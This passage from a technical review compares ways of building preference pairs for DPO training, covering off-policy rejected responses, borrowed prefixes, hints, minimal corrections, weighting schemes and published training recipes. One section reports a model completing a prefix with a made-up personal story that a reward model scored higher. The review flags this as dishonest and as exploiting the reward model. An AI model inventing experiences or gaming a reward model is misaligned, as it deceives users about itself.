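| 72B | Sampled | 65.0 | 65.1 | 65.9 | 66.7–67.5 |
| 7B | Greedy | 59.6 | 58.6 | 58.9 | 59.8–60.5 |
| 14B | Greedy | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.0 | 63.6–64.4 |
| 32B | Greedy | 66.0 | 65.8 | 65.4 | 65.8–66.9 |
| 72B | Greedy | 66.5 | 68.0 | 68.3 | 68.1–68.6 |

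With sampled solutions, students trained against a smaller model's rejected solutions did better than students trained against either kind of their own failures, in all 18 combinations of student and smaller model. The smaller models used only 1 to 50% of the compute that the students needed to generate rejected solutions. Students up to 32B did worse when trained against their own failures than when trained without any rejected solutions.

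The advantage shrinks with greedy decoding, where 13 of the 18 combinations still win, and at 72B it almost disappears. Students trained on their own current failures lose 3 to 6 points when sampling replaces greedy decoding, compared with 1 to 3 points for students trained on smaller models' failures. Training against a policy's likely outputs spreads their probability over alternatives, which would produce this pattern. Part of the harm may therefore come from making the policy less concentrated rather than less capable. Consistent with this, the 14B student trained on its own current failures solved 73.7% of problems at least once in four attempts, more than when it was trained on failures from three of the four smaller models.

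The result also holds on other tests, though less uniformly. On four external programming benchmarks, 16 of the 18 combinations beat both kinds of the model's own failures. In a separate mathematics study with DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher, 11 of 14 did so on MATH-500. The three exceptions were all at the 72B model size.

Cai and colleagues also mixed rejected solutions from the two sources for the 14B student. As the share from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model rose from 0 to 100%, the sampled score rose from 59.73% to 63.28%. Half of that gain came from raising the share to 25%.

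### Gibberish and shuffled solutions

Cai and colleagues corrupted a small model's failed solutions in stages to find out what makes them useful. They first assigned each solution to a different problem, then shuffled its tokens so that it was no longer valid code, and finally replaced it with gibberish of the same length. The scores are for sampled solutions.

| Student | No rejected solution | Gibberish | Wrong problem, shuffled | Wrong problem | Right problem |
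|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 56.3 | 57.4 | 57.9 | 58.6 | 58.5 |
| 14B | 60.9 | 60.9 | 61.7 | 62.0 | 62.6 |
| 32B | 64.5 | 64.5 | 65.2 | 65.3 | 65.5 |
| 72B | 65.0 | 65.2 | 65.7 | 66.4 | 67.5 |

Much of the benefit remains when the rejected solution belongs to another problem, so that part can't come from correcting a specific mistake. Even shuffled code tokens give better results than gibberish at every model size. Some of the differences between columns are small, and three runs with the 14B student's own original failures, on slightly different data, ranged from 59.4 to 59.7, so the order of the columns is more convincing than any single difference.

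Comparing the two tables shows that, for students up to 32B, gibberish was a better rejected response than the student's own failure. Small models' failures do help, but much of their advantage over the students' own failures comes from the harm that the students' own failures do.

### The transfer bound

Cai and colleagues explain the differences with a simplified model of DPO, in which the gradient $g(y)$ of each response keeps its initial value throughout training. Let $u$ be the gradient of the student's expected success on the task, and $\hat u$ the same vector scaled to length 1. For a source $Q$ of rejected responses and a comparison source $Q_0$, they define the net transfer

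$$\kappa_Q = \Big\langle \hat u,\; \mathbb{E}_{Q_0}[g(y)] - \mathbb{E}_{Q}[g(y)] \Big\rangle$$

This is positive if replacing $Q_0$ with $Q$ turns the first update towards greater success. The chosen responses are the same in both cases and cancel. After training with a total step size $\tau$, the student's advantage is at least

$$\frac{\beta\,\tau\,\|u\|}{2}\,\kappa_Q \;-\; E$$

The error term $E$ grows with $\tau^2$, so the guarantee is useful only for short training runs.

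Net transfer depends on how the chosen and rejected programs differ, as an example from Cai and colleagues shows. The task is to return the largest number in a list, and the correct program is `max(xs)`. If the rejected program returns `min(xs)`, DPO reinforces choosing the maximum. If it is a near miss that returns `max(0, max(xs))`, both programs choose the maximum, so that feature cancels and training only discourages the unnecessary zero. Cai and colleagues suspect that a capable student's failures are mostly near misses, which leave little contrast to learn from. But a student that already chooses the maximum has nothing to learn from the pair with `min(xs)`, and the near-miss pair would correct its actual mistake.

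The bound describes when one source beats another, but it can't predict which one will, because $\kappa_Q$ can't be observed directly. It does imply that net transfer should rise when rejected responses are less likely under the reference policy, provided that the more likely ones offer less useful contrast. To test this, Cai and colleagues took eight failed solutions to each problem from one model and selected either less likely or more likely ones, matched for length and for the fraction of tests passed. The less likely solutions gave better results for all five source models. The largest difference was 63.14% against 61.88%, with solutions from a 1.5B model.

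However, likelihood can't explain the whole gap between sources. The 14B student's own original failures selected for low likelihood averaged −0.36 nats per token and gave 59.9%. The 7B model's failures selected for high likelihood averaged −0.18 nats per token and gave 61.5%.

### Reconciling the results with the case for on-policy responses

The harm from on-policy failures is surprising because, in theory, training against them should help at the first step. Let $p$ be the probability that the policy solves a problem. The gradients of the policy's log-probabilities average to zero over all its solutions, so their average over wrong solutions is $-\nabla p/(1-p)$. Lowering the log-probability of those solutions therefore moves the policy along $\nabla p$, which raises $p$. This argument no longer applies as training continues, because the stored failures no longer come from the current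 policy.

One possible explanation is that programming tasks are verifiable. Unit tests make every label reliable, whichever model wrote the failed solution, so a small model's failures are safe to use. This would not explain why the student's own failures are harmful. Li and Khashabi also found weak evidence that on-policy pairs work better for mathematics and code.

Prior training on the teacher's answers is a more promising explanation. A student that has learned from GPT-4o's solutions probably produces failures that look much like the chosen solutions, and similar responses have entangled gradients. When the rejected responses were the 14B student's own current failures, DPO lowered their log-probability by 16 nats and that of the chosen solutions by 7, measured on 512 fixed problems. When the rejected responses were a 3B model's failures, the falls were 63 and 10 nats. Students of every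 size also did better with their own failures from before this training than with their current ones when Cai and colleagues sampled the solutions. These earlier failures still gave worse results than smaller models' failures, so similarity to the teacher is at most part of the cause.

The chosen responses were also off-policy throughout the study. Pairing them with the policy's own failures, as in He and colleagues' failed run, trains the policy away from its harmless habits as well as its mistakes. A small model's failures have less of this effect. Pan and colleagues got good results with teacher-like chosen responses and the policy's own rejected ones, but they refreshed the rejected responses during training, so the effect weakened as the policy changed.

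The formula for perfect training doesn't settle the question either. Won and colleagues found that the ideal rejected responses come from close to the reference policy, but they assumed that the reference policy also writes the chosen ones. With a teacher's chosen responses, the same algebra gives

$$Q(y\mid x) \;\propto\; P(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}{\pi^*(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}$$

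which is close to the teacher. Of the sources that Cai and colleagues tested, the distilled student probably resembled the teacher most, and its failures gave the worst sampled results. Their training lasted only about 95 updates, far too few to approach the perfect solution.

A direct test would repeat the programming experiment with the student's own correct solutions as the chosen responses. If smaller models' failures still gave better results as rejected responses, the advantage would not depend on a teacher. In the closest existing result, Geng and colleagues improved an 8B model by 0.4 points by training it to prefer its own answers to a 3B model's, but they did not compare the 3B model's answers with the 8B model's own as rejected responses.

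## Methods that try to raise the margin while staying close to the policy

Producing a chosen response that is clearly better than the policy's usual answer often takes help from another model, but that model doesn't have to write the whole response. It can write the first few words, give a hint, or correct mistakes in the policy's own answer. These methods aim for a larger reward margin without the irrelevant differences in wording and layout that come with another model's text. A developer can also keep pairs whose responses are unlike the policy's own and give them less weight in the loss.

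### Borrowing the opening words

Wang and colleagues designed InCo-DPO around the observation that the start of an answer is a good predictor of its final quality. They scored the first 100 tokens of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers and then the complete answers, and the two scores had a correlation of 0.81. Some answers were shorter than 100 tokens, which inflates the correlation because their two scores are identical.

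In InCo-DPO, a stronger model, usually Qwen2.5-72B, writes the first two to eight tokens of an answer and the policy writes the rest. The policy completes five answers per prompt, the reward model ArmoRM scores them, and DPO trains on the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers. Both answers in a pair are therefore almost entirely the policy's own text.

| Policy | Who writes the responses | Consistency weight | Average reward | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
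|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | Qwen | 0.54 | 0.151 | 65.8 | 54.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Policy | 0.91 | 0.147 | 68.4 | 56.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Qwen, then policy | 0.90 | 0.150 | 71.9 | 60.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | Qwen | 0.60 | 0.151 | 46.9 | 35.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | Policy | 1.01 | 0.144 | 48.1 | 35.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | Qwen, then policy | 0.89 | 0.146 | 50.6 | 37.9 |

Four borrowed tokens gave Gemma's answers about three quarters of the reward advantage that Qwen's complete answers had, but eight gave Llama's answers less than a third. InCo-DPO raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 by 3.5 points for Gemma and 2.5 for Llama, compared with using the policies' own samples. With prompts from HelpSteer2, Gemma's gain was 7.3 points.

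Part of the gain may come from tuning. Wang and colleagues searched over four learning rates and three prefix lengths for InCo-DPO, but used settings recommended in the SimPO paper when training on the policy's own samples. When they used the SimPO loss instead of DPO, the advantage on AlpacaEval 2 shrank to 0.9 points for Gemma and 0.2 for Llama.

Prefixes of two to ten borrowed tokens gave the best win rates. The average reward rose quickly over the first ten tokens, then more slowly, and fell once the prefix exceeded 50 tokens. The consistency weight fell as the prefix grew.

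The first few words can matter this much because they often commit the policy to a type of answer. One prompt asked for a specific time the writer had made a positive impact on someone's life. Gemma's ordinary answer, which explained that a language model has no personal experiences, scored 0.08 under ArmoRM. When Qwen supplied the opening words "A few years ago", Gemma continued with a made-up story about tutoring a girl called Sarah, which scored 0.23. Wang and colleagues present this as an improvement, which it is by ArmoRM's standard, but a developer who wants an honest model would prefer the first answer. A method that raises the reward this efficiently can also exploit the reward model's mistakes efficiently.

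If all five answers to a prompt start with the same prefix, that prefix cancels out of the DPO loss, because both responses in any pair contain the same tokens in the same context. Training then directly teaches the policy only how to continue from a good opening. The policy's ability to write such an opening can improve only indirectly, through shared parameters.

Wang and colleagues also tried pairs in which Qwen always wrote the chosen response and the policy wrote the rejected one, dropping every pair in which the policy's answer scored higher. The resulting model did worse than one trained only on the policy's own samples. The same problem arose for He and colleagues when other models always wrote the chosen response, which is further evidence that DPO goes wrong when the source of a response reveals its label.

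### Trading consistency for margin through temperature

InCo-DPO lets the policy finish its answers at a temperature of 0.6, compared with 0.8 for the ordinary samples. The lower temperature makes up for some of the consistency lost to the borrowed opening. Wang and colleagues tested four temperatures with Gemma and a prefix of four tokens:

| Temperature | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
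| Consistency weight | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Reward margin | 0.0148 | 0.0153 | 0.0157 | 0.0162 |
| Average reward | 0.1498 | 0.1498 | 0.1498 | 0.1497 |
| Length-controlled win rate | 70.9 | 71.9 | 72.4 | 70.6 |

This comparison shows the trade-off unusually directly because the prompts, the models and the average reward stay the same. Raising the temperature widens the reward margin by 9% and lowers the consistency weight by 5%. The win rate peaks at an intermediate temperature, as expected if both properties matter. Wang and colleagues conclude that the pairs are too similar when the temperature is too low, and that the text is too unlike the policy's when it is too high.

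But the evidence for a peak is weak. The four win rates span only 1.8 points, and a win rate near 71% on 805 prompts has a standard error of about 1.6 points. Comparing models on the same prompts removes some of that error, but chance differences between training runs add more. The table is better evidence that moderate changes in either property make little difference within this range.

The table also shows results for the prefix without the lower temperature. At 0.8, the temperature of the ordinary samples, the prefix lowers the consistency weight from 0.91 to 0.86. The win rate is still 2.2 points higher than with Gemma's own samples, so the prefix seems to help on its own. No control tested the lower temperature alone, with Gemma writing complete answers at 0.6.

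A weight of 0.86 also makes the borrowed text look closer to the policy than it is. The fall from 0.91 is 0.057 nats per token, or roughly 11 nats over a 200-token answer. If the four borrowed tokens account for all of it, each lowers the log-probability by nearly 3 nats. By comparison, choosing the best of 100 samples gives a KL divergence from the policy of at most 3.6 nats for the entire response. A few very unlikely tokens at the start barely change an average over 200 tokens, though they may change the answer more than anything that follows.

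### A policy that did better with another model's text

Wang and colleagues found one policy, Mistral-Base, for which complete answers from Qwen worked better than its own samples. Mistral-Base is a Mistral-7B model with supervised fine-tuning but no preference training. They sampled five answers per prompt from each model, paired each model's best answer with its worst, and trained Mistral-Base on each set of pairs under the same conditions. Qwen's pairs gave a clearly higher length-controlled win rate.

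They suggest that distribution mismatch does less harm to a policy with little post-training, so the quality of the responses matters more. Zhou and colleagues also found off-policy pairs slightly better for Mistral-Base and on-policy pairs better for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, but their explanation is simpler. They argue that Mistral-Base writes poor answers and that training on its own samples teaches it to imitate them.

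A small experiment by Wang and colleagues supports the simpler reason. Gemma-2-2B is fully instruction-tuned but much weaker than the 9B version. Its own samples and Qwen's answers produced nearly identical win rates, 50.4% and 50.7%, so the advantage of on-policy pairs can disappear even in a policy with extensive post-training. InCo-DPO raised the same model to 56.1%, a larger gain than it gave the 9B model with the same prompts.

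### Longer prefixes in speech generation

In October 2026, Vu and colleagues published a test of the same idea on two text-to-speech models, CosyVoice and GPT-SoVITS. Their version, Bridge, differs from InCo-DPO in two ways. The expert supplies 40 to 80% of the tokens instead of the first few, and only the chosen response contains expert speech, while the rejected response is always the model's own. Bridge trains for one epoch on these mixed responses, then for a second on complete expert recordings and newly sampled rejected responses.

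The table gives word error rates under DPO. The word error rate is the share of words that differ from the intended text when speech recognition software transcribes the output, so lower is better.

| Model | Expert | Before training | Complete expert speech | Bridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CosyVoice | Human recordings | 3.87 | 4.59 | 4.26 |
| GPT-SoVITS | Human recordings | 9.50 | 18.12 | 9.50 |
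| CosyVoice | Qwen3-TTS | 3.87 | 3.27 | 4.27 |
| GPT-SoVITS | Qwen3-TTS | 9.50 | 7.54 | 7.01 |

With human recordings, Bridge reversed some or all of the deterioration caused by using complete recordings, but neither GPT-SoVITS nor CosyVoice ended up better than it started. With synthetic speech from Qwen3-TTS, Bridge slightly increased GPT-SoVITS's gain but eliminated CosyVoice's.

The mixed responses may not have caused that last result. CosyVoice improved during the first epoch, and its error rate rose by 1.04 points (95% confidence interval 0.68 to 1.50) during the second, when the chosen responses became complete expert speech. Vu and colleagues suspect that the new rejected responses caused the rise. These came from the improved model, so training against them may have discouraged what it had just learned. The experiment can't confirm this, because the second epoch also reset the optimiser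 and changed the chosen responses.

The results suggest that InCo-DPO's success may not carry over to other designs, because a short opening shared by both responses is very different from a long expert passage that appears only in the chosen one.

### Giving the policy a hint

In Reflective Preference Optimization (RPO), Zhao and Li have the policy answer a second time with a hint in its prompt. They applied the method to LLaVA-1.5, a model that answers questions about images and often describes objects that aren't there. After LLaVA describes an image, GPT-4V, a stronger model that can also see the image, compares the description with a reference answer and writes the hint, such as a reminder to check an object's colour. The second answer becomes the chosen response, and the first becomes the rejected one.

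They trained on 4,000 examples and measured how often the model hallucinated on AMBER, a benchmark of 1,004 images with annotated objects. The figures are the percentage of descriptions that contain a hallucination:

| Chosen response | LLaVA 7B | LLaVA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 34.7 | 31.8 |
| Reference answer | 16.1 | 17.7 |
| Policy's answer without a hint | 14.5 | 15.6 |
| Policy's answer, hint from Qwen3-VL-8B | 11.0 | 13.0 |
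| Policy's answer, hint from GLM-4V | 10.8 | 12.1 |
| Policy's answer, hint from GPT-4V | 10.5 | 11.9 |

Most of the improvement did not require hints. The 7B model's rate fell by 20 points without them and by another 4 with them. Hints from a small open model worked almost as well as those from GPT-4V, which makes the method cheap. Reference answers were the worst choice at both sizes, even though they should contain the fewest errors.

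Zhao and Li report no error bars. With 1,004 images, each rate has a standard error of about 1 point from the choice of images alone. The difference between 10.5% and 14.5% is probably real, and similar gains on the 13B model support it. The 1.6-point difference between reference answers and unhinted answers could be chance for either model alone, though it has the same direction on both. They also copied the scores of competing methods from the original papers, so the training runs and evaluation may have differed. Their method's lead of 1.1 points over the best competitor on the 7B model is therefore too small to mean much.

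The reason they give for the hint's effect does not hold up as well as the results. Write $h$ for the hint and $\delta(y)$ for how much the hint raises the log-probability of an answer:

$$\delta(y) = \log\pi_\theta(y\mid x,h) - \log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

According to one of their equations, the hint raises the expected log-probability gap between the second answer and the first by the average of $\delta$. According to another, the KL divergence between the hinted and unhinted policies is also the average of $\delta$. The two equations together give

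$$\text{gain in the log-probability gap} \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,h)}[\delta(y)] \;=\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,h)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

In RPO's own theory, each additional nat of margin adds exactly one nat of distance from the policy that answers the bare prompt. This contradicts the claim that RPO increases the margin while remaining strictly on-policy.

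The loss then leaves out this gain, because its preference term scores the chosen response without the hint. Suppose 5% of the policy's answers about bread credit yeast, the hint raises this to 100%, and the wording is otherwise equally varied. The KL divergence is then 3.0 nats. The chosen response is on average 0.2 nats more probable than a first answer when scored with the hint, but 2.8 nats less probable when scored without it, as in the loss. The hint therefore can't help in the way the theory describes, but it does help by making the second answer better, which widens the reward margin.

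None of this counts against the method. A hint that changes only the relevant fact moves the answer no further from the policy than any other method would have to. In practice, a hint may also change the answer's style, for example by making the policy comment on its own correction. Zhao and Li did not measure how far their hinted answers were from the unhinted policy.

The full loss has two more terms. One trains the policy to give the hinted answer without the hint, by shrinking the KL divergence above. The other rewards the probability of the reference answer, so RPO also trains on off-policy text. The 7B model's hallucination rate was 12.1% without the first term and 13.7% without either. If the run without hints kept the reference-answer term, changing the chosen response accounts for 2.4 points of the 4-point reduction from hints, and distilling the hinted answers for the other 1.6.

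### Correcting the policy's own answers

In 2024, Karel D'Oosterlinck and colleagues proposed contrastive learning from AI revisions (CLAIR), in which a stronger model corrects an answer from the policy while changing as little as possible. The revision becomes the chosen response and the original becomes the rejected one. Since the two share most of their wording, their differences should be relevant to quality, and the policy can't lower the loss just by imitating another model's style.

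The shared wording also creates a problem, because similar responses have overlapping gradients and DPO may lower the probability of both. Zhao and Li confirmed that such pairs are similar. The KL divergence between chosen and rejected responses averaged 0.15 for corrected answers, 0.17 for two free samples from the policy and 0.29 for hinted answers. They interpret the low value as a weak signal, but a precise correction should also produce a low value, because it changes only what is wrong, which may be one word in a hundred.

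D'Oosterlinck and colleagues paired their data with a new loss, Anchored Preference Optimization (APO), to deal with this. APO controls the probability of each response separately, whereas DPO constrains only the difference between the two. Vu and colleagues tested one variant, APO-zero, on speech models with complete human recordings as the chosen responses. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the probability of expert speech rose in 99.8% of their test cases under APO-zero and in none under DPO. When they lowered $\beta$ to 0.01, CosyVoice's error rate rose from 4.6% to 29.8% under DPO but stayed between 3.7% and 3.8% under APO-zero. The test did not use corrected answers, so it supports APO itself more than its combination with CLAIR. DPO could also improve speech while lowering the probability of expert speech. With Qwen3-TTS as the expert, it did so and reduced CosyVoice's error rate from 3.9% to 3.3%.

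Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO*, solved the distance problem from the other end. They also start from minimal corrections, but they move the policy towards the corrected text before DPO begins. Their method, On-Policy Alignment DPO (OPA-DPO), has four steps:

1. LLaVA-1.5 describes a set of images.
2. GPT-4V marks the errors sentence by sentence, rates their severity and corrects them with minimal changes.
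3. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on the corrected answers and on reference answers.
4. DPO starts from this fine-tuned model, which also becomes the new reference policy. Both the corrected and the reference answers serve as chosen responses, and the original answer is the rejected one.

One additional loss term trains the model to assign a lower probability to a correct answer when random masking hides 30% of the image, so that its answers depend on the picture. Another keeps the chosen responses from losing probability.

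The experiments include both steps separately. Coverage is the percentage of the annotated objects that the model mentions:

| Training | 7B hallucinations | 7B coverage | 13B hallucinations | 13B coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7 | 51.6 | 31.8 | 51.9 |
| Fine-tuning only | 23.2 | 52.8 | 21.4 | 54.1 |
| DPO only | 22.6 | 48.0 | 27.5 | 50.4 |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 11.6 | 47.9 | 12.8 | 48.3 |

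For the 7B model, either step alone removes about a third of the hallucinations. If each step removed the same share when combined as it does alone, the hallucination rate after both would be 15.1% for the 7B model and 18.5% for the 13B model. The actual rates are lower, so fine-tuning seems to make DPO more effective as well as reducing hallucinations itself. This is good evidence for the method, though it comes from single runs.

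Some of the improvement comes from caution. After DPO, the models mention fewer of the objects that are in the picture, whereas fine-tuning alone had slightly increased this coverage. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the models avoid uncertain statements after DPO.

Their theoretical argument claims too much, because DPO can still learn a response that is very unlikely under the reference policy, though producing it often requires a large KL divergence. They reason that any policy that produces such a response has an almost infinite KL divergence from the reference, so DPO can never learn it. But a language model doesn't assign exactly zero probability to a text, and the KL divergence depends on how often the new policy produces it. If a correction has a log-probability of −100 nats under the reference policy, producing it 1% of the time adds about 0.9 nats of KL divergence, which is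 quite tolerable. Producing it half the time adds about 49.

Yang and colleagues also measured how far each stage moved the 7B model on 200 heavily corrected answers. DPO alone moved it 0.04 nats per token from the original model. Fine-tuning moved it 0.28, and DPO afterwards moved it only 0.03 from the fine-tuned version. They conclude that DPO can't move the model far enough towards the corrected answers by itself. However, the fine-tuning stage used a learning rate 20 times as high, so it would have moved the model further even if DPO had no particular trouble with off-policy text.

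In OPA-DPO, the corrected answers become on-policy because fine-tuning moves the reference policy towards them. The final model is 0.37 nats per token from the original, nearly ten times as far as after DPO alone. The KL penalty is measured from the new reference policy, so it excludes the distance already moved. This may be worthwhile for a developer who wants fewer hallucinations, but fine-tuning on outside text still poses the same risks to the original model's other abilities.

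### Giving distant pairs less weight

Zhou and colleagues' Weighted Preference Optimization (WPO) changes the loss but keeps the responses the same. It is based on a thought experiment in which one samples pairs endlessly from the current policy and keeps only those in the dataset, because only those have labels. Each pair would appear in proportion to the product of the policy's probabilities for its two responses, so weighting the existing pairs by that product would imitate on-policy training.

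In practice the product of the two probabilities is far too small to use. For the bread pair before training, it is $e^{-100}$. WPO replaces each probability with the consistency weight, which is an average per token, and multiplies the DPO loss by the weights of both responses. It treats the weights as constants when computing the gradient. An on-policy pair with two weights of 0.91 has its loss multiplied by 0.83, and an off-policy pair with two weights of 0.54 has its loss multiplied by 0.29. The off-policy pair still counts about a third as much as the on-policy one, whereas under the original argument it would count for practically nothing.

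WPO's weights also leave out the source's probabilities. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* trains reward models with the exact ratios of the policy's probability to the source's, and proves an error bound that grows in proportion to the largest ratio. If the policy's log-probability for each response in a pair is 10 nats higher than the source's, the ratio for the pair is $e^{20}$, or nearly 500 million. WPO's mild weights are not exact, but they avoid this instability.

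Zhou and colleagues trained each model five times with different random seeds. In the "mixed" data, the candidates were five of the policy's own samples and one answer from GPT-4 Turbo. The table gives the mean length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, with the standard deviation over seeds, and the accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Before preference training, Mistral-Base scored 9.5% on AlpacaEval 2 and 38.9% on GSM8K, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 26.0% and 75.8%.

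| Policy | Data | DPO win rate | WPO win rate | DPO maths | WPO maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | Other models | 20.6 ± 0.7 | 24.4 ± 1.4 | 30.2 | 32.6 |
| Mistral-Base | Mixed | 37.9 ± 1.2 | 42.0 ± 1.7 | 32.2 | 30.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | Other models | 28.2 ± 0.5 | 33.8 ± 1.3 | 74.7 | 72.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | Mixed | 44.2 ± 1.2 | 45.8 ± 1.3 | 75.1 | 66.7 |

The gains with other models' responses are much larger than the variation between seeds. Weighting also helped three other losses, though it added only 0.4 points to SimPO. Plain DPO on the mixed data still beat WPO on other models' responses by more than 10 points for both policies, so weighting was not a substitute for better data. GPT-4 Turbo wrote some of the mixed responses, labelled the pairs and judged the benchmark, which may exaggerate that difference.

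On mathematics, WPO did worse than DPO in three of the four settings, and training on the mixed data left Llama 9 points below its starting score. Wang and colleagues had a more serious problem with Llama. After WPO training on four of its own samples and one answer from Qwen, it scored 16.4% on Arena-Hard, down from 21.2% before any preference training. They guess that WPO makes Llama forget what it learned earlier. The drop in mathematics fits that explanation, although neither study tested it.

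WPO looked most useful for the answers that Gemma had rewritten from Qwen's, which had a high reward but a low consistency weight:

| Responses | Consistency weight | AlpacaEval 2, DPO | AlpacaEval 2, WPO | Arena-Hard, DPO | Arena-Hard, WPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borrowed opening | 0.90 | 71.9 | 73.1 | 60.8 | 63.7 |
| Rewritten | 0.68 | 68.4 | 75.7 | 56.9 | 61.0 |

With DPO, training on the rewritten answers worked no better than training on Gemma's own samples. WPO improved their result on AlpacaEval 2 by 7.3 points, six times the gain for answers with a borrowed opening. The larger gain for data further from the policy suggests that WPO can recover part of the performance lost to distance. On Arena-Hard, the rewritten answers gained 4.1 points and those with borrowed openings gained 2.9, but the borrowed openings still scored higher. Wang and colleagues did not run WPO on purely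 on-policy pairs, which would show how much of the gain is unrelated to distance.

Zhou and colleagues tested which response's weight matters by using only one at a time. Weighting by the rejected response alone worked about as well as the full method, while weighting by the chosen response alone did worse than plain DPO in most settings. They conclude that rejected responses should be on-policy and that this matters much less for chosen ones.

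That conclusion conflicts with Cai and colleagues' programming experiments, in which less probable rejected solutions gave better results. WPO's weights may instead help by limiting how far training suppresses rejected responses. DPO usually lowers the probability of these responses, and WPO recomputes its weights as the policy changes, so a pair counts for less as its rejected response becomes less probable. In the bread example, the rejected response falls from −1.0 to −1.2 nats per token, which would cut its consistency weight from about 0.90 to 0.74 if the denominator stayed the same. This effect would also explain why DPO's performance on Mistral-Base dropped sharply after two epochs while WPO's stayed steady for five. Freezing the weights at their initial values would separate the two explanations. If the gain survived, it would come from choosing on-policy pairs, and if it disappeared,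 from limiting further suppression of the same rejected responses.

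## What published training recipes do

Some developers who release a model also describe its preference data, and a few publish the data. Their reports show which pairs they chose when they had to pay for the whole pipeline. In 2024, well-known open recipes relied partly on responses from the developers' own recent models. In 2025, two open releases instead paired an answer from a strong outside model with one from a much weaker outside model.

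### Llama 3 and Tülu 3

Meta trained Llama 3 in rounds, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). After each round, Meta deployed several models, sampled two responses to each prompt from two different models, and asked annotators how strongly they preferred one over the other, on a four-grade scale from "marginally better" to "significantly better". Meta trained only on pairs in the top two grades, in effect filtering them by human-judged reward margin. For some prompts, an edited version of the chosen response ranked above both originals.

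The filter fits Deng and colleagues' later finding that pairs with a reward margin near zero did worse than random ones.

Meta trained its reward model on all the preference data collected so far, but used only the latest batches for DPO. The responses in these batches came from recent models, so they were probably close to what the policy would write, though not strictly on-policy. Tang and colleagues' shuffling experiment suggests that slightly outdated samples do little harm. After DPO, Meta collected new preferences and began the next round.

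For *Tulu 3* (2024), the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit research institute, replaced human annotators with a model. According to *Research in the Wild* (Geng and Lambert, 2026), GPT-4o judged responses from 22 models, and the best became the chosen response while a lower-quality one became the rejected response. Ai2 then used reinforcement learning, with rewards for answers that a program can check.

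Ai2 built the preference data for its next model, OLMo 2, in a similar way. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) lists 17 outside models as sources of responses, in addition to the policy itself after supervised fine-tuning.

Other developers have followed Tülu 3 in mixing on-policy responses into their preference data. *Dicta-LM 3.0* (2026), which describes a Hebrew model, cites Tülu 3 for its decision to add the model's own responses. A controlled experiment by He and colleagues supports this choice, since mixed pairs did best when reward margins were equal.

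### A strong model's answer over a much weaker one's

Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* (2025) describes a 3-billion-parameter model that can answer directly or write out its reasoning first. For direct answers, Hugging Face reused the Tülu 3 preference data. For reasoning, it made new pairs, with Qwen3-32B's response as chosen and Qwen3-0.6B's as rejected. It therefore labelled these pairs by model size, and it describes no further filter on the margin.

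Neither set contains SmolLM3's own samples. However, Qwen3-32B also generated some of SmolLM3's supervised fine-tuning data, so SmolLM3's style was probably closer to Qwen3-32B's than to that of a model whose outputs it had not been trained on.

Hugging Face trained on these pairs with APO, the loss that D'Oosterlinck and colleagues had paired with corrected answers. It reports in its release post that APO was more stable than DPO and gave better results in internal tests. Hugging Face did no reinforcement learning after this step. It averaged several APO checkpoints, then merged the result (weighted 0.9) with an earlier checkpoint (weighted 0.1) to recover the ability to handle long texts.

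Ai2 used the same two Qwen models for Olmo 3 Think, a reasoning model with 7-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions. *Olmo 3* (2025) gives two reasons. First, few open models publish their reasoning, so Ai2 could not assemble a varied pool of models like Tülu 3's. Second, supervised training on Qwen3-32B's answers had stopped helping, but Geng and colleagues' delta learning experiments suggested that those answers could still be useful as one side of a preference pair.

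Ai2 tested this on a development version of the 7B model, which averaged 70.3% over ten benchmarks before this stage. Further supervised training on the chosen responses lowered the average to 64.5%, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 72.9%. Qwen3-32B scored higher than the policy on all ten benchmarks, so imitating a better model can make a policy worse. Ai2 suspects that the chosen responses were weaker than the reasoning the policy had already learned from. DPO did not raise every score. The score on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, rose from 58.8% to 66.3%, but the score on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, fell from 79.7% to 75.2%.

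Reinforcement learning came next. In single runs, the 7B model averaged 70.1% with supervised fine-tuning alone, 72.7% after DPO, 71.9% after reinforcement learning without DPO, and 74.1% after both. Preference training on off-policy pairs therefore still helped when reinforcement learning followed.

Olmo 3 got nearly on-policy training at a later stage, reinforcement learning, which uses responses that the policy has recently generated. Generating these responses took a lot of compute. For the 32B reasoning model, Ai2 used 20 machines for sampling and 8 for training, and the training machines were still idle 75% of the time because they had to wait for new responses. Preference pairs from other models are easier to reuse, because a developer can generate them once and train models of several sizes on them.

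### Widening the margin in Olmo 3 Instruct

For Olmo 3 Instruct, which answers without long reasoning, Ai2 had more models to choose from. It first tried updating the OLMo 2 pipeline with newer models to generate responses and GPT-4.1 to judge them. When the average score did not improve, Ai2 suspected that most of the new models were so good that chosen and rejected responses hardly differed in quality.

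It made two changes to widen the reward margin. Two of the four responses to each prompt now had to come from a list of seven weaker models, and the lowest-scored response always became the rejected one. The table shows the results for a development version of the 7B model. BIG-Bench Hard is a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

| Preference data | Average of nine benchmarks | MATH | BIG-Bench Hard | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2 |
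|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.9 | 65.5 | 47.7 | 83.2 | 23.8 |
| OLMo 2 data | 55.5 | 71.3 | 55.6 | 84.5 | 35.2 |
| Newer models and judge | 55.4 | 72.2 | 51.2 | 80.8 | 47.5 |
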